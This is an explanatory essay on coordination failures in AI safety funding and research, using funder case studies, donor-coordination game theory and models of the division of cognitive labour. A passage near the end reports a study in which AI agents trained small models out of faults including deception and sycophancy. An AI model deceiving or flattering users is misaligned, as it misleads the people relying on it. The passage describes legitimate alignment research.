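# How AI safety funding and effort are coordinated, and how projects could be prioritised

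## Who decides what AI safety work gets done

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence systems under human control and to stop them from causing large-scale harm. It includes technical research, such as testing what a model can do or working out how it arrives at its answers, and governance, meaning laws, standards, international agreements and the advocacy behind them. It also includes training and supporting the people who do this work. Companies, governments, foundations, private donors and researchers each choose their own projects, often without knowing what the others have chosen, and no central body plans the field's agenda.

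In a hypothetical case, two researchers ask for $150,000 to check whether a popular safety test still works on newer models. Two funders like the application, but each assumes the other will fund it, because the other always funds this kind of work, and saves its own money for something more obscure. Neither contacts the other. After waiting four months, the researchers take jobs elsewhere, and the check never happens. Meanwhile, both funders give to a well-known testing organisation, which ends up with more money than it can spend on the staff it can hire that year.

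Funders rarely explain a refusal in public, so it's hard to identify a real project that went unfunded in exactly this way, but at least one evaluator has described similar reasoning to that in the story. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) describes his work as one of twelve evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn. He strongly marked down anything that recruits or trains newcomers, partly because he expected other funders to favour it. He also put a low value on large grants to METR, which tests frontier AI models, because everybody already knew its work was good and he wanted to save his budget for projects with fewer alternatives. Either choice is sensible for one evaluator, but a project can go unfunded if the others are also assuming that he will support it.

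Sometimes, rather than decline, each funder waits to see whether another will pay first. *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, written by the organisers of an earlier grant round, calls this "donor-chicken". Nonprofit AF's *Foundations, stop playing the reckless game of Funding-Chicken* makes the same complaint about foundations in general, and adds that a new group can't build the track record funders want until one of them funds it.

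### The basic terms

A *project* is a piece of work that could be funded or staffed separately, from one person's study to a whole organisation. A *gap* is a project that informed people would want done but nobody funds or staffs, like the abandoned check on the safety test. *Duplication* is money or effort spent on what others already cover, when a further attempt or replication is no longer worthwhile. Two teams testing a surprising result is ordinary science, but a fifth team building the same tool because it hadn't heard of the other four is duplication.

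*Marginal value* is the good done by the next dollar or worker, rather than the average across all of them. If a testing organisation's first $2 million pays for every researcher it can find, a third million would sit in the bank and do very little good, even though the average dollar so far has done a lot. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without a given grant or worker. If another funder would have paid for the same work a month later, the grant only made the work happen a month sooner.

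*Displacement*, which donors call "funging", happens when one funder's grant causes another to give less to the same project. Suppose funder A plans to give a project $300,000. Funder B gives it $200,000 first, and A cuts its own grant to $100,000. The project has the same $300,000 it would have had without B. B has in effect funded whatever A does with the $200,000 it saved, which B may not value.

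Displacement need not involve conflict between funders. One of SFF's 2026 evaluators wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, is often happy for more flexible donors to skip the organisations it fully funds and support good projects that it won't fund. But those donors need to know which organisations Good Ventures fully funds, and the evaluator thought that SFF's evaluators paid too little attention to this.

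### Who chooses

AI companies employ safety researchers and decide what they work on, and a few also give money or computing power to outsiders. Governments run research programmes. Foundations give away a founder's or a family's money, while donor advisers have little money of their own and advise wealthy people on where to give. Researchers also make some of these choices, since an academic on a salary can often change subject without asking a funder.

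*Regranting* means giving a chosen person a budget from which to make grants on their own judgement. In August 2023, regrantors on the grant platform Manifund gave $143,000 to Timaeus, then a planned six-month research project with no earlier funding. A *request for proposals* is a funder's public call for applications on stated subjects. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and several partners ran one on multi-agent safety (the risks when many AI systems interact) that closed in August 2026.

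Projects reach these people in very different ways. The examples below are based on Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as it stood on 1 November 2026.

| Kind of decision-maker | Example | How a project reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Mostly through its own research; open calls for some kinds of work |
| Foundation | OpenAI Foundation | No application route for AI safety |
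| Donor adviser | Longview Philanthropy | Its own research; occasional calls, none open |
| Pooled fund | Astralis Foundation | No unsolicited requests |
| Shared funding round | SFF | A long application and, first, a smaller fast grant |
| Regranting platform | Manifund | A public proposal that any regrantor or donor can back |
| Training organisation | BlueDot Impact | Short forms, with decisions on its smallest grants in about five days |
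| Government | AI Forge (DARPA and the National Science Foundation) | Abstracts from US universities |
| Company | Mercor | Rolling applications from US and UK institutions |

None of the five funders that Manifund expects to give the most in 2026 accepts every kind of AI safety proposal from any applicant. Coefficient Giving comes closest, with open calls and a general application form for work that builds the field's capacity. A researcher without contacts therefore deals mostly with smaller funders and can only guess at the larger ones' plans.

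The funders also divide up the field differently. Coefficient Giving groups its AI safety grants under visibility, safeguards and capacity. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Comparing the two lists won't show what both funders have missed.

### The path of a grant

Before applying for anything, a researcher with an idea tries to find out whether somebody else is already working on it. Papers show what people were doing some time ago. Grant databases are more current but incomplete. In 2026, Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million to Resolution, the research organisation that absorbed Timaeus, but Manifund noted that Coefficient Giving's database leaves it out.

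Funders have the reverse problem of wanting work that nobody offers to do. *What's wrong with grantmaking* distinguishes passive grantmaking, where grantmakers evaluate the proposals they receive, from active grantmaking, where they go looking for work to fund. Passive grantmaking generally requires the person with a good idea to also be able to carry it out. Active grantmaking can match an idea with someone able to do the work, but it takes time that busy grantmakers don't have and assumes they already know somebody suitable.

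The researcher then fills in a form for each funder, and each funder sees only the applications it receives. Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the software behind SFF's rounds, described the result in July 2026 when he launched Lightcone Commons, a platform on which funders share applications. He wrote that information about grantees is scattered across the internet and that it is often very hard to tell how much more money an organisation could use. Applicants also have good reason to oversell themselves.

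SFF's evaluations are hurried. In the 2024 round, Mowshowitz read most applications once and glanced at selected links. The 2026 evaluator reports that SFF asked for a one-hour skim of some 150 to 200 applications, with a score for each. SFF's administrators replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 and could divide the work among themselves. This doesn't resolve the evaluator's more serious complaint, which is that SFF's evaluators by default lack the knowledge of particular organisations that professional grantmakers elsewhere have, and that the software doesn't draw attention to an applicant's runway (how long its money will last).

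In a 2026 conversation published by Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, Habryka said that a shared funding round has to guard against evaluators who rank an organisation low because they expect someone else to pay for it. He proposed that the funder decide last, after reading everyone's reasoning.

SFF takes five months from the application deadline to make funding decisions, though it has a faster route for small grants. Meanwhile, applicants don't know whether to hire, and other funders don't know whether to step in. Applicants may not be able to rely on a provisional yes either. Habryka told Chen that in 2026 SFF blocked fast grants to about 25 advocacy organisations that had been expecting them, and he roughly guessed that the grants were worth $3 million to $10 million. He was preparing a rival platform at the time, but SFF's own administrators later conceded, in a statement that Manifund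 quotes, that the round had "created confusion and uncertainty" and delayed grants.

After a year or so, the money runs out and the project has to apply again. According to the 2026 evaluator, nobody at SFF is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. Timaeus succeeded in renewing its funding. SFF gave it $455,000 in late 2023, SFF and Manifund's regrantors both continued to fund it in 2024, and Coefficient Giving granted it $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. Apart Research was already established when it had to appeal to the public for money. Its own explanation, in *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, is that very few funders support AI safety community-building at all.

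Arkose, which held introductory calls with experienced machine-learning professionals, announced in 2025 that it was closing for lack of money, after calls with 311 people. Several funders had told it that it was close to their bar but didn't quite meet it. One commenter thought that no other organisation filled its niche. Arkose's main evidence of impact was that 78% of those it spoke to said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, which is a self-report and doesn't establish what they went on to do. An outsider can't tell from the closure whether each funder looked hard and was right to refuse, or whether each would have paid half, and this makes funding gaps much harder to count than grants.

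### Money and people's time

So far money has been scarce, but the field also has to allocate people's time, and some areas can be short of people while others are short of money. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker wrote that his team had spent years looking for right-of-centre AI policy work to fund, and that the bottleneck was good opportunities. He acknowledged that Good Ventures was unwilling to pay for some of that work, but said his team regularly recommended such projects to other donors. Chen argues more generally that when money is plentiful, organisations, people and good ideas become scarce. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched a public call for founders to start new AI safety organisations, offering from $200,000 to more than $200 million, which suggests that it did not already have enough capable founders to fund.

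A grant can pay someone's salary within a month, but it can't supply the years of practice they need to become a competent researcher, or a senior colleague with time to supervise them. BlueDot Impact's career grants, of up to $200,000, give people time to move into the field, but someone still has to teach and then employ them.

People who can judge proposals are also scarce. FAR.AI, a research organisation, had $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give away, and explained on its *Grantmaking* page that it could consider only researchers nominated by trusted experts because its evaluation capacity was limited.

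Organisations lose people faster than they find them, and funding that arrives a year late doesn't bring a team back together. When AI Safety Support, which helped newcomers enter the field, closed for lack of funding, a commenter on *Shutting down AI Safety Support* observed that people who don't get paid tend to quit and move on.

*We need unhobbled donors* argues that some kinds of giving can only come from particular donors, because the source of the funds affects the recipient's influence. For example, a watchdog is less credible if it takes money from a company it monitors. A field could therefore have plenty of money in total but none suitable for a given project.

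### Why market prices do not settle it

In an ordinary market, buyers who badly want something offer more for it, and the higher price attracts suppliers. AI safety mostly lacks such buyers. Nearly everyone benefits from research that makes AI systems safer, whether or not they paid for it, so few people have a reason to pay. Donors fund the work instead, but they own nothing that gains value if it succeeds. *How to spend 100x more on safety*, Manifold's notes for a talk, likens this system to a command economy and lists budgeting by cost rather than value among the faults of grants. Under such budgeting, a study that changes the field gets the same funding as one nobody reads if both need the same people for the same time.

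In Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Chen and a colleague point out that start-up investors race one another to back a promising company because the first to invest makes the most money. A charitable donor who waits gives up no profit and keeps the money for something else. To show what the early donors to Timaeus would have earned as investors, the paper credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023. This gives a 53-fold return, which would turn the regrantors' $143,000 into $7.6 million, more than Manifund had ever budgeted for regranting. The 20% is a guess, as the paper says. A more serious problem is that the calculation measures success by how much a later funder chose to give, which is never tested against paying customers as a start-up's valuation eventually is.

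AI companies largely set the market price of researchers' time, according to what the work is worth to them. Mowshowitz notes that most people at AI safety charities could work for those companies instead, so staying has a high opportunity cost. If anything, wages pull people away from neglected work that has no commercial use. Prices can help within the field when one organisation sells software or services to another, and Chen would like to see more of this, but they don't show whether the abandoned safety check was worth $150,000.

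### From a few donors to many

For most of its history, the field had only a few donors to keep track of. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and received about $137 million in donations in its first four years, roughly a third of it from Elon Musk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*. Open Philanthropy was prominent among the other donors, and *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* attributes much of the year-to-year variation in its recorded giving to the timing of its multi-year grants. In early 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to ChainCatcher's *FTX Charity Fund FTX Future Fund team collectively resigns* (2022). The fund's staff resigned on 10 November as FTX collapsed, and Fortune's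 *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported it the next day. In their open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many it had already committed to. By November 2026 Manifund's bulletin profiled thirteen funders and funding platforms, with Coefficient Giving alone planning to allocate about $1 billion to catastrophic risks that year. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), for years a main source of small grants, had announced its closure that August, and a successor fund took its place. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects new money from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public, and predicts that by default they will coordinate badly with other funders and waste a good deal of it. He was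 about to become an evaluator on the platform he was recommending, so he had some interest in the diagnosis, but the arithmetic supports it, since three funders form three pairs who might each be waiting for the other to pay, and thirteen form seventy-eight.

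## Models of how researchers divide themselves among problems

Researchers, like donors, have to guess what everyone else will do. A researcher who picks a problem because it looks the most promising may be the fortieth person to pick it for that reason, and a fortieth person usually adds little. Philosophers of science have built mathematical models of this choice, and economists have built similar ones of firms deciding what to invent. The models leave out nearly everything about real laboratories, but they help identify when individually sensible choices produce a bad division of work, and roughly how much is lost as a result.

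### Backing the method that looks worse

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a group of chemists who all want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs of it, or build toy models and guess. They agree that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only the toy models would have worked, and the group never finds the answer. No chemist misreads the evidence, but none has a reason to try the method that looks worse, even though the group needs someone to try it.

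Kitcher thought geology had been luckier. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists appeared to have shown that no available force could move a continent, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Even someone who thinks du Toit was unreasonable can be glad that he continued.

To work out how many people the worse method deserves, Kitcher gives each method a return function, p(n), which is the chance that the method produces the answer if n people work on it. In the simpler of his two versions,

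p₁(n) = c₁(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ)

Here c₁ is a ceiling, the chance of success that the method approaches as more and more people try it, and k measures how quickly extra workers bring it up to that ceiling. The second method has a lower ceiling, c₂. With N people in total, and assuming for simplicity that the two methods never both succeed, the group does best when the number on the better method is

n = N/2 + (ln c₁ − ln c₂)/2k

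So the better method gets half of the people plus a correction, which matters less as the group grows. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 chemists, k is 0.1, and the ceilings are 0.6 and 0.3. If everybody uses the better method, the group succeeds with probability 0.60. If 53 use it and 47 use the other, the probability is 0.89. Once 50 people are using X-rays, one more adds little to the chance that X-rays will work, and that person is much more useful trying the other method in case X-rays are the wrong tool.

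Kitcher then replaced his high-minded chemists with selfish ones who only want the prize for finding the structure. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so each of the n people on the first method has a chance of p₁(n)/n. One of them will switch if

p₂(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1) > p₁(n)/n

When k is large enough, the chemists stop switching near n = N × c₁/(c₁ + c₂). In the illustration, they stop at a split of 68 and 32, which gives the group a 0.887 probability of success, compared with 0.894 for the best possible split. The group therefore gets almost all the benefit of hedging from chemists who are motivated only by vanity.

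This result depends on a lone defector being able to make useful progress. In Kitcher's other version, a method gets almost nowhere until it has a critical mass of people. If it needs m people to reach its ceiling, then p(n) = c(3n² − 2n³/m)/m² for any n up to m. With the same ceilings and m = 20, each chemist has a 0.6% chance of the prize when all 100 work on X-rays. A chemist who leaves to build toy models alone has about a 0.2% chance, so nobody leaves. But if a laboratory director takes ten people with her, each of the ten has a 1.5% chance, so moving improves their odds. Kitcher concluded that a certain amount of local autocracy can make a research community more flexible. A funder who pays for a whole new team at once could have the same effect.

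### Ten researchers and two problems

Kitcher's chemists have one question and two ways of answering it, so a field with many open questions needs a slightly different example. Ten researchers can each work on problem A or problem B, and solving either is worth the same. Each researcher on A independently solves it with probability 0.2, and each researcher on B with probability 0.1.

If n people choose A, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The expected number of problems solved is therefore

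(1 − 0.8ⁿ) + (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁻ⁿ)

If the people working on a problem share its credit equally, the expected credit is (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/n for each of the n people on A and (1 − 0.9ᵐ)/m for each of the m people on B.

| People on A and B | Expected problems solved | Expected credit for each person on A | Expected credit for each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.89 | 0.089 | – |
| 9 and 1 | 0.97 | 0.096 | 0.100 |
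| 8 and 2 | 1.02 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 7 and 3 | 1.06 | 0.113 | 0.090 |
| 6 and 4 | 1.08 | 0.123 | 0.086 |
| 5 and 5 | 1.08 | 0.134 | 0.082 |

If the researchers consider only their own odds of solving a problem, all ten choose A. Once they care about credit, one of them moves to B, because working there alone is worth 0.100 and a tenth share of A is worth only 0.089. A second person has no reason to follow, since they would give up 0.096 on A for half the credit on B, which is worth 0.095. The person already on B has no reason to return, since that would reduce their share from 0.100 to 0.089. Nine on A and one on B is the only stable split. Even if a coordinator starts by placing five people on each problem, people on B will move to A one at a time until only one remains on B.

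The best split is five and five, although six and four is worse by less than 0.0001. Researchers choosing for themselves don't keep to an even split, because a newcomer to A gets an average share of the credit, part of which would otherwise have gone to the people already on A. A sixth person on A could expect 0.123 of credit, but would raise the chance of solving A by only 0.2 × 0.8⁵, or 0.066.

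In the illustration of Kitcher's model, competition for credit closed 98% of the gap between putting everyone on the stronger method and the best split. Here it closes only 39% of the gap between putting everyone on A and the best split, so we can't assume that competition is enough in general. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) likewise argues that a good division depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand. An institution could make the split of five and five stable here by rewarding each person for what their own presence adds. It would be only just stable, because the fifth person on B adds only slightly more there than they would as the sixth person on A.

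The advice reverses if A and B are two routes to the same answer, so that one success is enough. The group would then do best to put all ten people on A, which gives a 0.89 chance of success, compared with 0.81 for an even split. Kitcher's chemists had to divide themselves between methods because a method could fail for everyone using it at once. Here, each person's chance of success is independent, so having ten people on A already protects the group against individual failures.

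### The priority rule

Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever made it first, however close the runner-up was. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explains this custom as a way of allocating effort that works especially well when a second success brings society little benefit. In the example of the ten researchers, if everyone who solved A got full credit, working on A would always be worth 0.2 and working on B 0.1, so nobody would ever leave A.

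Strevens also compared the priority rule with a scheme that rewards every research programme according to its expected value. As Romero summarises the argument in *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017), people would spread out under either scheme, but the priority rule sends more of them to the stronger programme because succeeding first matters, and Strevens considers this more efficient. Whether it is more efficient depends on how many would have chosen the stronger programme anyway. Among the ten researchers, for example, too many choose the stronger problem. Strevens's later paper, *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), examines ways in which the rule might fall short.

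One difficulty is that scientists get credit for their work only when others hear about it. James Sakoda invented computational models of segregation before Thomas Schelling did and published his one issue earlier in the same journal, but social scientists know the idea as the Schelling model. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) recounts this case and then simulates a community of 100 scientists who hear about discoveries through a network of colleagues. A tenth of them belong to a group that at first found it hard to enter the field. Newcomers choose between two research programmes according to the odds of a discovery and the odds that someone like them will get credit for it. The community started at the best split between the programmes, 70 and 30, but quickly moved away from it.

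The loss to science in this simulation is small, though. The stronger programme succeeds with probability n/(n + 10) when n people work on it, and the weaker with probability m/(m + 50) when m people do. The best split of the hundred people produces at least one success 92.2% of the time, compared with 90.9% if all of them join the stronger programme. The unfairness to the overlooked scientists seems more serious than the misallocation.

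### Racing for quick and prominent problems

Economists get similar results for inventors who compete for profit. In *The Direction of Innovation* (2017), Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus find that firms race towards easy projects, because a rival may finish those first, while a slower project will probably still be available next year. They also find that firms don't capture the full value of what they invent, so a firm has little reason to take a first step that makes ten later inventions possible if other firms will profit from them.

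Patents and prizes can't easily fix this. Bryan and Lemus show that to steer firms efficiently, a policy has to account for inventions that nobody makes, and a prize for finished work provides no information about those. People looking for gaps in AI safety face a similar problem, because there is little record of projects that nobody started.

Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani, in *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), model people who solve problems and then move on to others. Competition puts too many people on the most valuable open problems and gets those problems solved too soon, at the expense of the rest. In their model, the total value of research ends up no higher than if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem that anybody tackles. The ten researchers come close to this result. With nine on A, each expects 0.096, slightly less than the person alone on B, although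 A is twice as easy.

Fame makes the crowding worse. Suppose A and B are still equally valuable, but A is more famous, so solving it earns double the credit. A tenth share of A is then worth 0.179, and nobody leaves for B. The economists' models fit academic researchers only loosely, because academics don't hold patents on their problems, but this part of the argument assumes only that people prefer more credit to less.

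### Searching when nobody knows the odds

In the models of credit, every scientist knows the odds of success, and most know where everyone else is working. Kitcher defended this assumption as an idealisation of rough judgements that scientists do make, for instance that too many people are using a method. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon dropped the assumption and built what *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg's project page, calls an epistemic landscape. Each point is an approach to research with a scientific payoff, and scientists learn the landscape only by exploring it.

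In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), Weisberg and Muldoon simulated "followers", who copy successful approaches already tried nearby, and "mavericks", who avoid what others have tried. Populations made up only of followers did badly, those made up only of mavericks did well, and adding a few mavericks to a population of followers helped. These results may seem to support funding people because they refuse to do what everyone else does.

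J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson examined the same model in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) and found errors behind its conclusions. They argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon hadn't shown any benefit from mixing strategies. They also gave reasons to doubt that copying others helps much when the landscape is complicated. The simulations are therefore weak support for backing contrarians. The case for covering several problems still holds, because it rests on the simpler argument from diminishing returns.

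Kevin Zollman studied what happens when researchers see each other's results. In his models, published in 2007 and 2010, scientists choose between two theories, test whichever looks better, and learn from the tests of the colleagues they are connected to. A community in which everyone sees every result agrees sooner, but is more likely to agree on the wrong theory. If the better theory happens to do badly in early tests, everyone sees those results and drops it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

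This is a weak argument for secrecy. The harm comes from everyone abandoning the losing theory, and a funder can prevent that more directly by paying a few people to keep testing it. Zollman found that stubborn researchers can protect a well-connected community in much the same way, which is also what Kitcher valued in du Toit. The effect also arises only when tests are noisy and the theories differ little, because clear results do no harm by spreading quickly. A list of who is working on what would prevent most accidental duplication without revealing which theory is winning.

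### When duplication is worth paying for

The priority rule makes sense if a second success adds nothing, which assumes that the first was real. Romero points out that peer reviewers check methods but don't rerun experiments, so scientists get credit for a finding whether or not it holds up. In the late 2000s the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with 11% of them. Other scientists had cited the studies Amgen couldn't repeat about as often as the ones it could.

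Researchers also get little reward for repeating someone else's work. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published a study in which people seemed to remember words better because of practice they did after the test. Three laboratories tried to replicate it and failed, and the journal that had published Bem's study rejected their paper because it didn't accept direct replications. A funder who wants replication will probably have to pay for it specifically, and to pay a different team, because the original one may repeat its own biases or use the same faulty instruments.

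Independent chances of success are another good reason for a second attempt. On problem A, the second person adds 0.16 to the expected number of solutions, the third adds 0.128 and the fourth adds 0.102. Each adds more than the 0.100 that the first person on B would add, so three people should duplicate the first person's work on A before a fifth person tries B.

The benefit of adding a second team depends heavily on how independent its attempt is from the first. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of being workable, and a team using a workable method succeeds 80% of the time. One team succeeds with probability 0.40. Adding a second team that uses the same method raises the probability that at least one succeeds to only 0.48, because half of the time the method is unworkable and both fail. Adding a team that uses a different method, with an independent 0.40 chance of success, raises it to 0.64.

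Deadlines can justify parallel attempts that would otherwise be wasteful. Suppose each team has an even chance of solving a problem within a year, independently of the others. A funder with plenty of time can pay one team and then pay a second only if the first fails, which gives a 75% chance of success and uses 1.5 team-years on average. If the funder needs the answer this year, it has to pay both teams at once, which gives the same 75% chance but uses two team-years, half a team-year more on average.

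But urgency can also be a reason to stop hedging between theories. Kitcher compares a community that commits everyone to the likelier of two rival theories with one that works on both until the evidence settles the matter. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each theory is true. Committing everyone gains u₁ if the theory is true and loses u₁ if it's false, while settling the dispute gains a smaller amount, u₂. If p is the chance that the true theory overcomes its current difficulties when enough people work on it, then dividing the community is better when

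p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

If the odds are 55 to 45 and u₂ is half of u₁, dividing is better whenever p is above 0.2. At 80 to 20, dividing is never better. The more valuable it is to act early on the right theory, the larger u₁ is relative to u₂, and the harder it is to justify continuing work on the second theory.

### Cheap labour from AI agents

These models only partly fit AI safety, because its researchers often don't know how many others are working on a problem, depend on funders and employers as well as on credit, and can't always recognise a correct answer, as Kitcher assumes they can. It is also less safe than it used to be to assume that labour is scarce. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents to train small models out of ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users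 what they want to hear). An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a human researcher. On all seven faults for which experienced researchers proposed methods, the agents beat the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average, though the humans couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Duplication costs little at these prices, at least where a benchmark can score the result, so people's time becomes more valuable for designing benchmarks and for working on problems that have none. But more agents don't necessarily make more independent attempts, and 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique. Letting agents read each other's results seemed to help rather than end the search too early. Removing their shared forum cut the improvement on sycophancy from 23.3% of what was possible to 17.1%,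 though Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on questions that are hard to check may contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. A second copy of the same agent could easily make the same error, so an independent check is probably the duplication most worth paying for in that research.

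## Models of several funders choosing among the same projects

Kitcher's chemists each wanted the prize, which gave some of them a reason to leave a crowded method. Funders who care only about results benefit just as much when somebody else pays for a project, so they have a reason not to fund even the best one. Two funders who agree on which project is best can therefore leave it unfunded.

### A favourite that both funders share

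Suppose two foundations, Alder and Birch, each have enough money to fund one project this year. They both like the same project, which is worth 10 to each of them. Each also has a second choice, worth 6 to itself and nothing to the other. If both fund the shared project, the extra money achieves nothing.

| | Birch funds the shared project | Birch funds its second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Alder funds the shared project | 10 each | Alder 10, Birch 16 |
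| Alder funds its second choice | Alder 16, Birch 10 | 6 each |

Each foundation wants the other to fund the shared project. If Alder knows that Birch will, it can spend its own budget on its second choice and get 16. If Alder knows that Birch won't, it should fund the shared project itself, since it then gets 10 instead of 6. The game has two stable outcomes, one where Alder pays and one where Birch pays, and its rules don't determine which will occur.

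If they don't talk, Alder can only guess at the probability, p, that Birch will fund the shared project. Alder gets 10 for certain if it funds that project, and 6 + 10p on average if it funds its second choice. These are equal when p is 0.4, and the same is true for Birch. In the mixed equilibrium, each foundation therefore funds the shared project with probability 0.4. The project goes unfunded 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and both foundations fund it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Each gets 10 on average, no more than if it always funded the shared project.

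The foundations do better if they share the cost. Each gives half a budget to the shared project, which is still worth 10 to both, and spends the other half on its second choice. If half a budget produces half the value there, each foundation gets 13. If it doesn't, perhaps because half a study is useless, the foundations can toss a coin to decide who pays for the shared project, which also gives each of them 13 on average. Neither agreement needs enforcement, because a foundation that withdraws its half, for example, gets only 6.

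The chance that the shared project goes unfunded, 36% in this example, rises as the funders' second choices get closer to it in value. If the second choices are worth s instead of 6, the chance is (s/10)², which is 4% when s is 2 and 81% when s is 9.

Adding funders makes the project more likely to go unfunded, even though it adds money. With n funders in the same position, the probability that nobody funds it is 0.6 raised to the power n/(n − 1). That is 46% for three funders and 57% for thirteen, the number that Manifund profiled in 2026. Real funders talk to one another, so these figures aren't predictions, but they show that extra money helps little when nobody knows who will pay.

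Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* describes the same failure and cites Ben Todd's proposal that donors give to any charity they think is among the best for their community to fund. This would stop Alder and Birch from neglecting the shared project, but they might then both pay for it, because the proposal doesn't specify which of them should.

### Displacement and the remedies donors have tried

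A foundation in this game can lose by revealing its plans, because if Alder learns from Birch that Birch will pay, Alder spends its money elsewhere. In 2014 the charity evaluator GiveWell, which advised Good Ventures, described this problem in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*. In GiveWell's example, two imaginary donors, Alice and Bob, each have a reason to hide their plans and wait for the other to give. GiveWell's ideal solution was for them to be honest and pay half each.

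GiveWell had just dealt with a real case, in which a donor told it privately that they would give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the donor's gift towards its own target, it would have recommended $1 million less from everyone else, and SCI would still have ended up with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the giving season, SCI would have ended up with about $7.3 million. They agreed on the midpoint of these two totals, $6.8 million, so the donor's $1 million raised SCI's total by about $500,000. GiveWell feared that taking full advantage of the information would discourage donors from sharing their plans in future.

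A commenter, Michelle Hutchinson, suggested a more cooperative arrangement in which one donor pays for the shared favourite and the other pays for whatever they jointly consider next best. This works well for donors with the same values. Alder and Birch see no value in each other's second choices, so they would still need to split the cost or toss a coin.

Good Ventures announced its grants before the December giving season so that individual donors could see what was left to fund. GiveWell decided against frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, because donors would use them to hold back when others gave, cancelling out one another's gifts. To prevent duplication, it planned to post a notice only when a charity was sure to reach its maximum.

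A funder can also avoid paying for a shared project by acting first. If Alder publicly and irrevocably commits its budget to its second choice, Birch's best response is to fund the shared project alone, and Alder gets 16.

The following year, GiveWell compared three policies for a large funder in *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015). The funder could wait and fill whatever gap remained ("funging"), match what individuals gave, or pay a fixed share regardless of what they gave. GiveWell later discussed these policies with an economist. Its notes, *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), include a compromise in which the funder pays half and later fills part of what remains. The table applies each policy to a project that needs $10 million and receives $2 million from individuals.

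| Policy of the large funder | Large funder gives | Project receives | Effect of one more dollar from an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill whatever remains | $8 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Match every dollar | $2 million | $4 million | $2 |
| Pay a fixed half | $5 million | $7 million | $1 |
| Pay half, then half of what remains | $6.5 million | $8.5 million | $0.50 |

If the large funder fully funds the project, individuals have no reason to contribute, but the policy that most encourages them to give leaves the project with the least money. Matching also makes the large funder's grants depend on other people's preferences. Ali noted that economists hadn't settled whether people give half as much when they know someone will match their gifts. He thought funding a fixed share was defensible because it gives individuals a clear target without negotiation. He expected donors to take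 perhaps a couple of years to notice that a large funder was cancelling out their gifts. Many people get a "warm glow" from giving, so some might continue after noticing.

GiveWell chose the fixed 50% share for 2015, but recommended that Good Ventures fully fund the most important gaps, which came to $24.9 million of the about $44.4 million it recommended in total. It chose 50% largely because basing the share on what individuals were likely to give would have been funging again. It also thought half was reasonable for one major donor alongside everyone else. GiveWell and Good Ventures dropped this approach in 2016, when Good Ventures began to set a budget for these charities in light of all its other giving. But Karnofsky kept the underlying principle in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (2016). He didn't want Open Philanthropy to gain a reputation for filling every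 good gap, because other donors would then avoid the causes it cared about.

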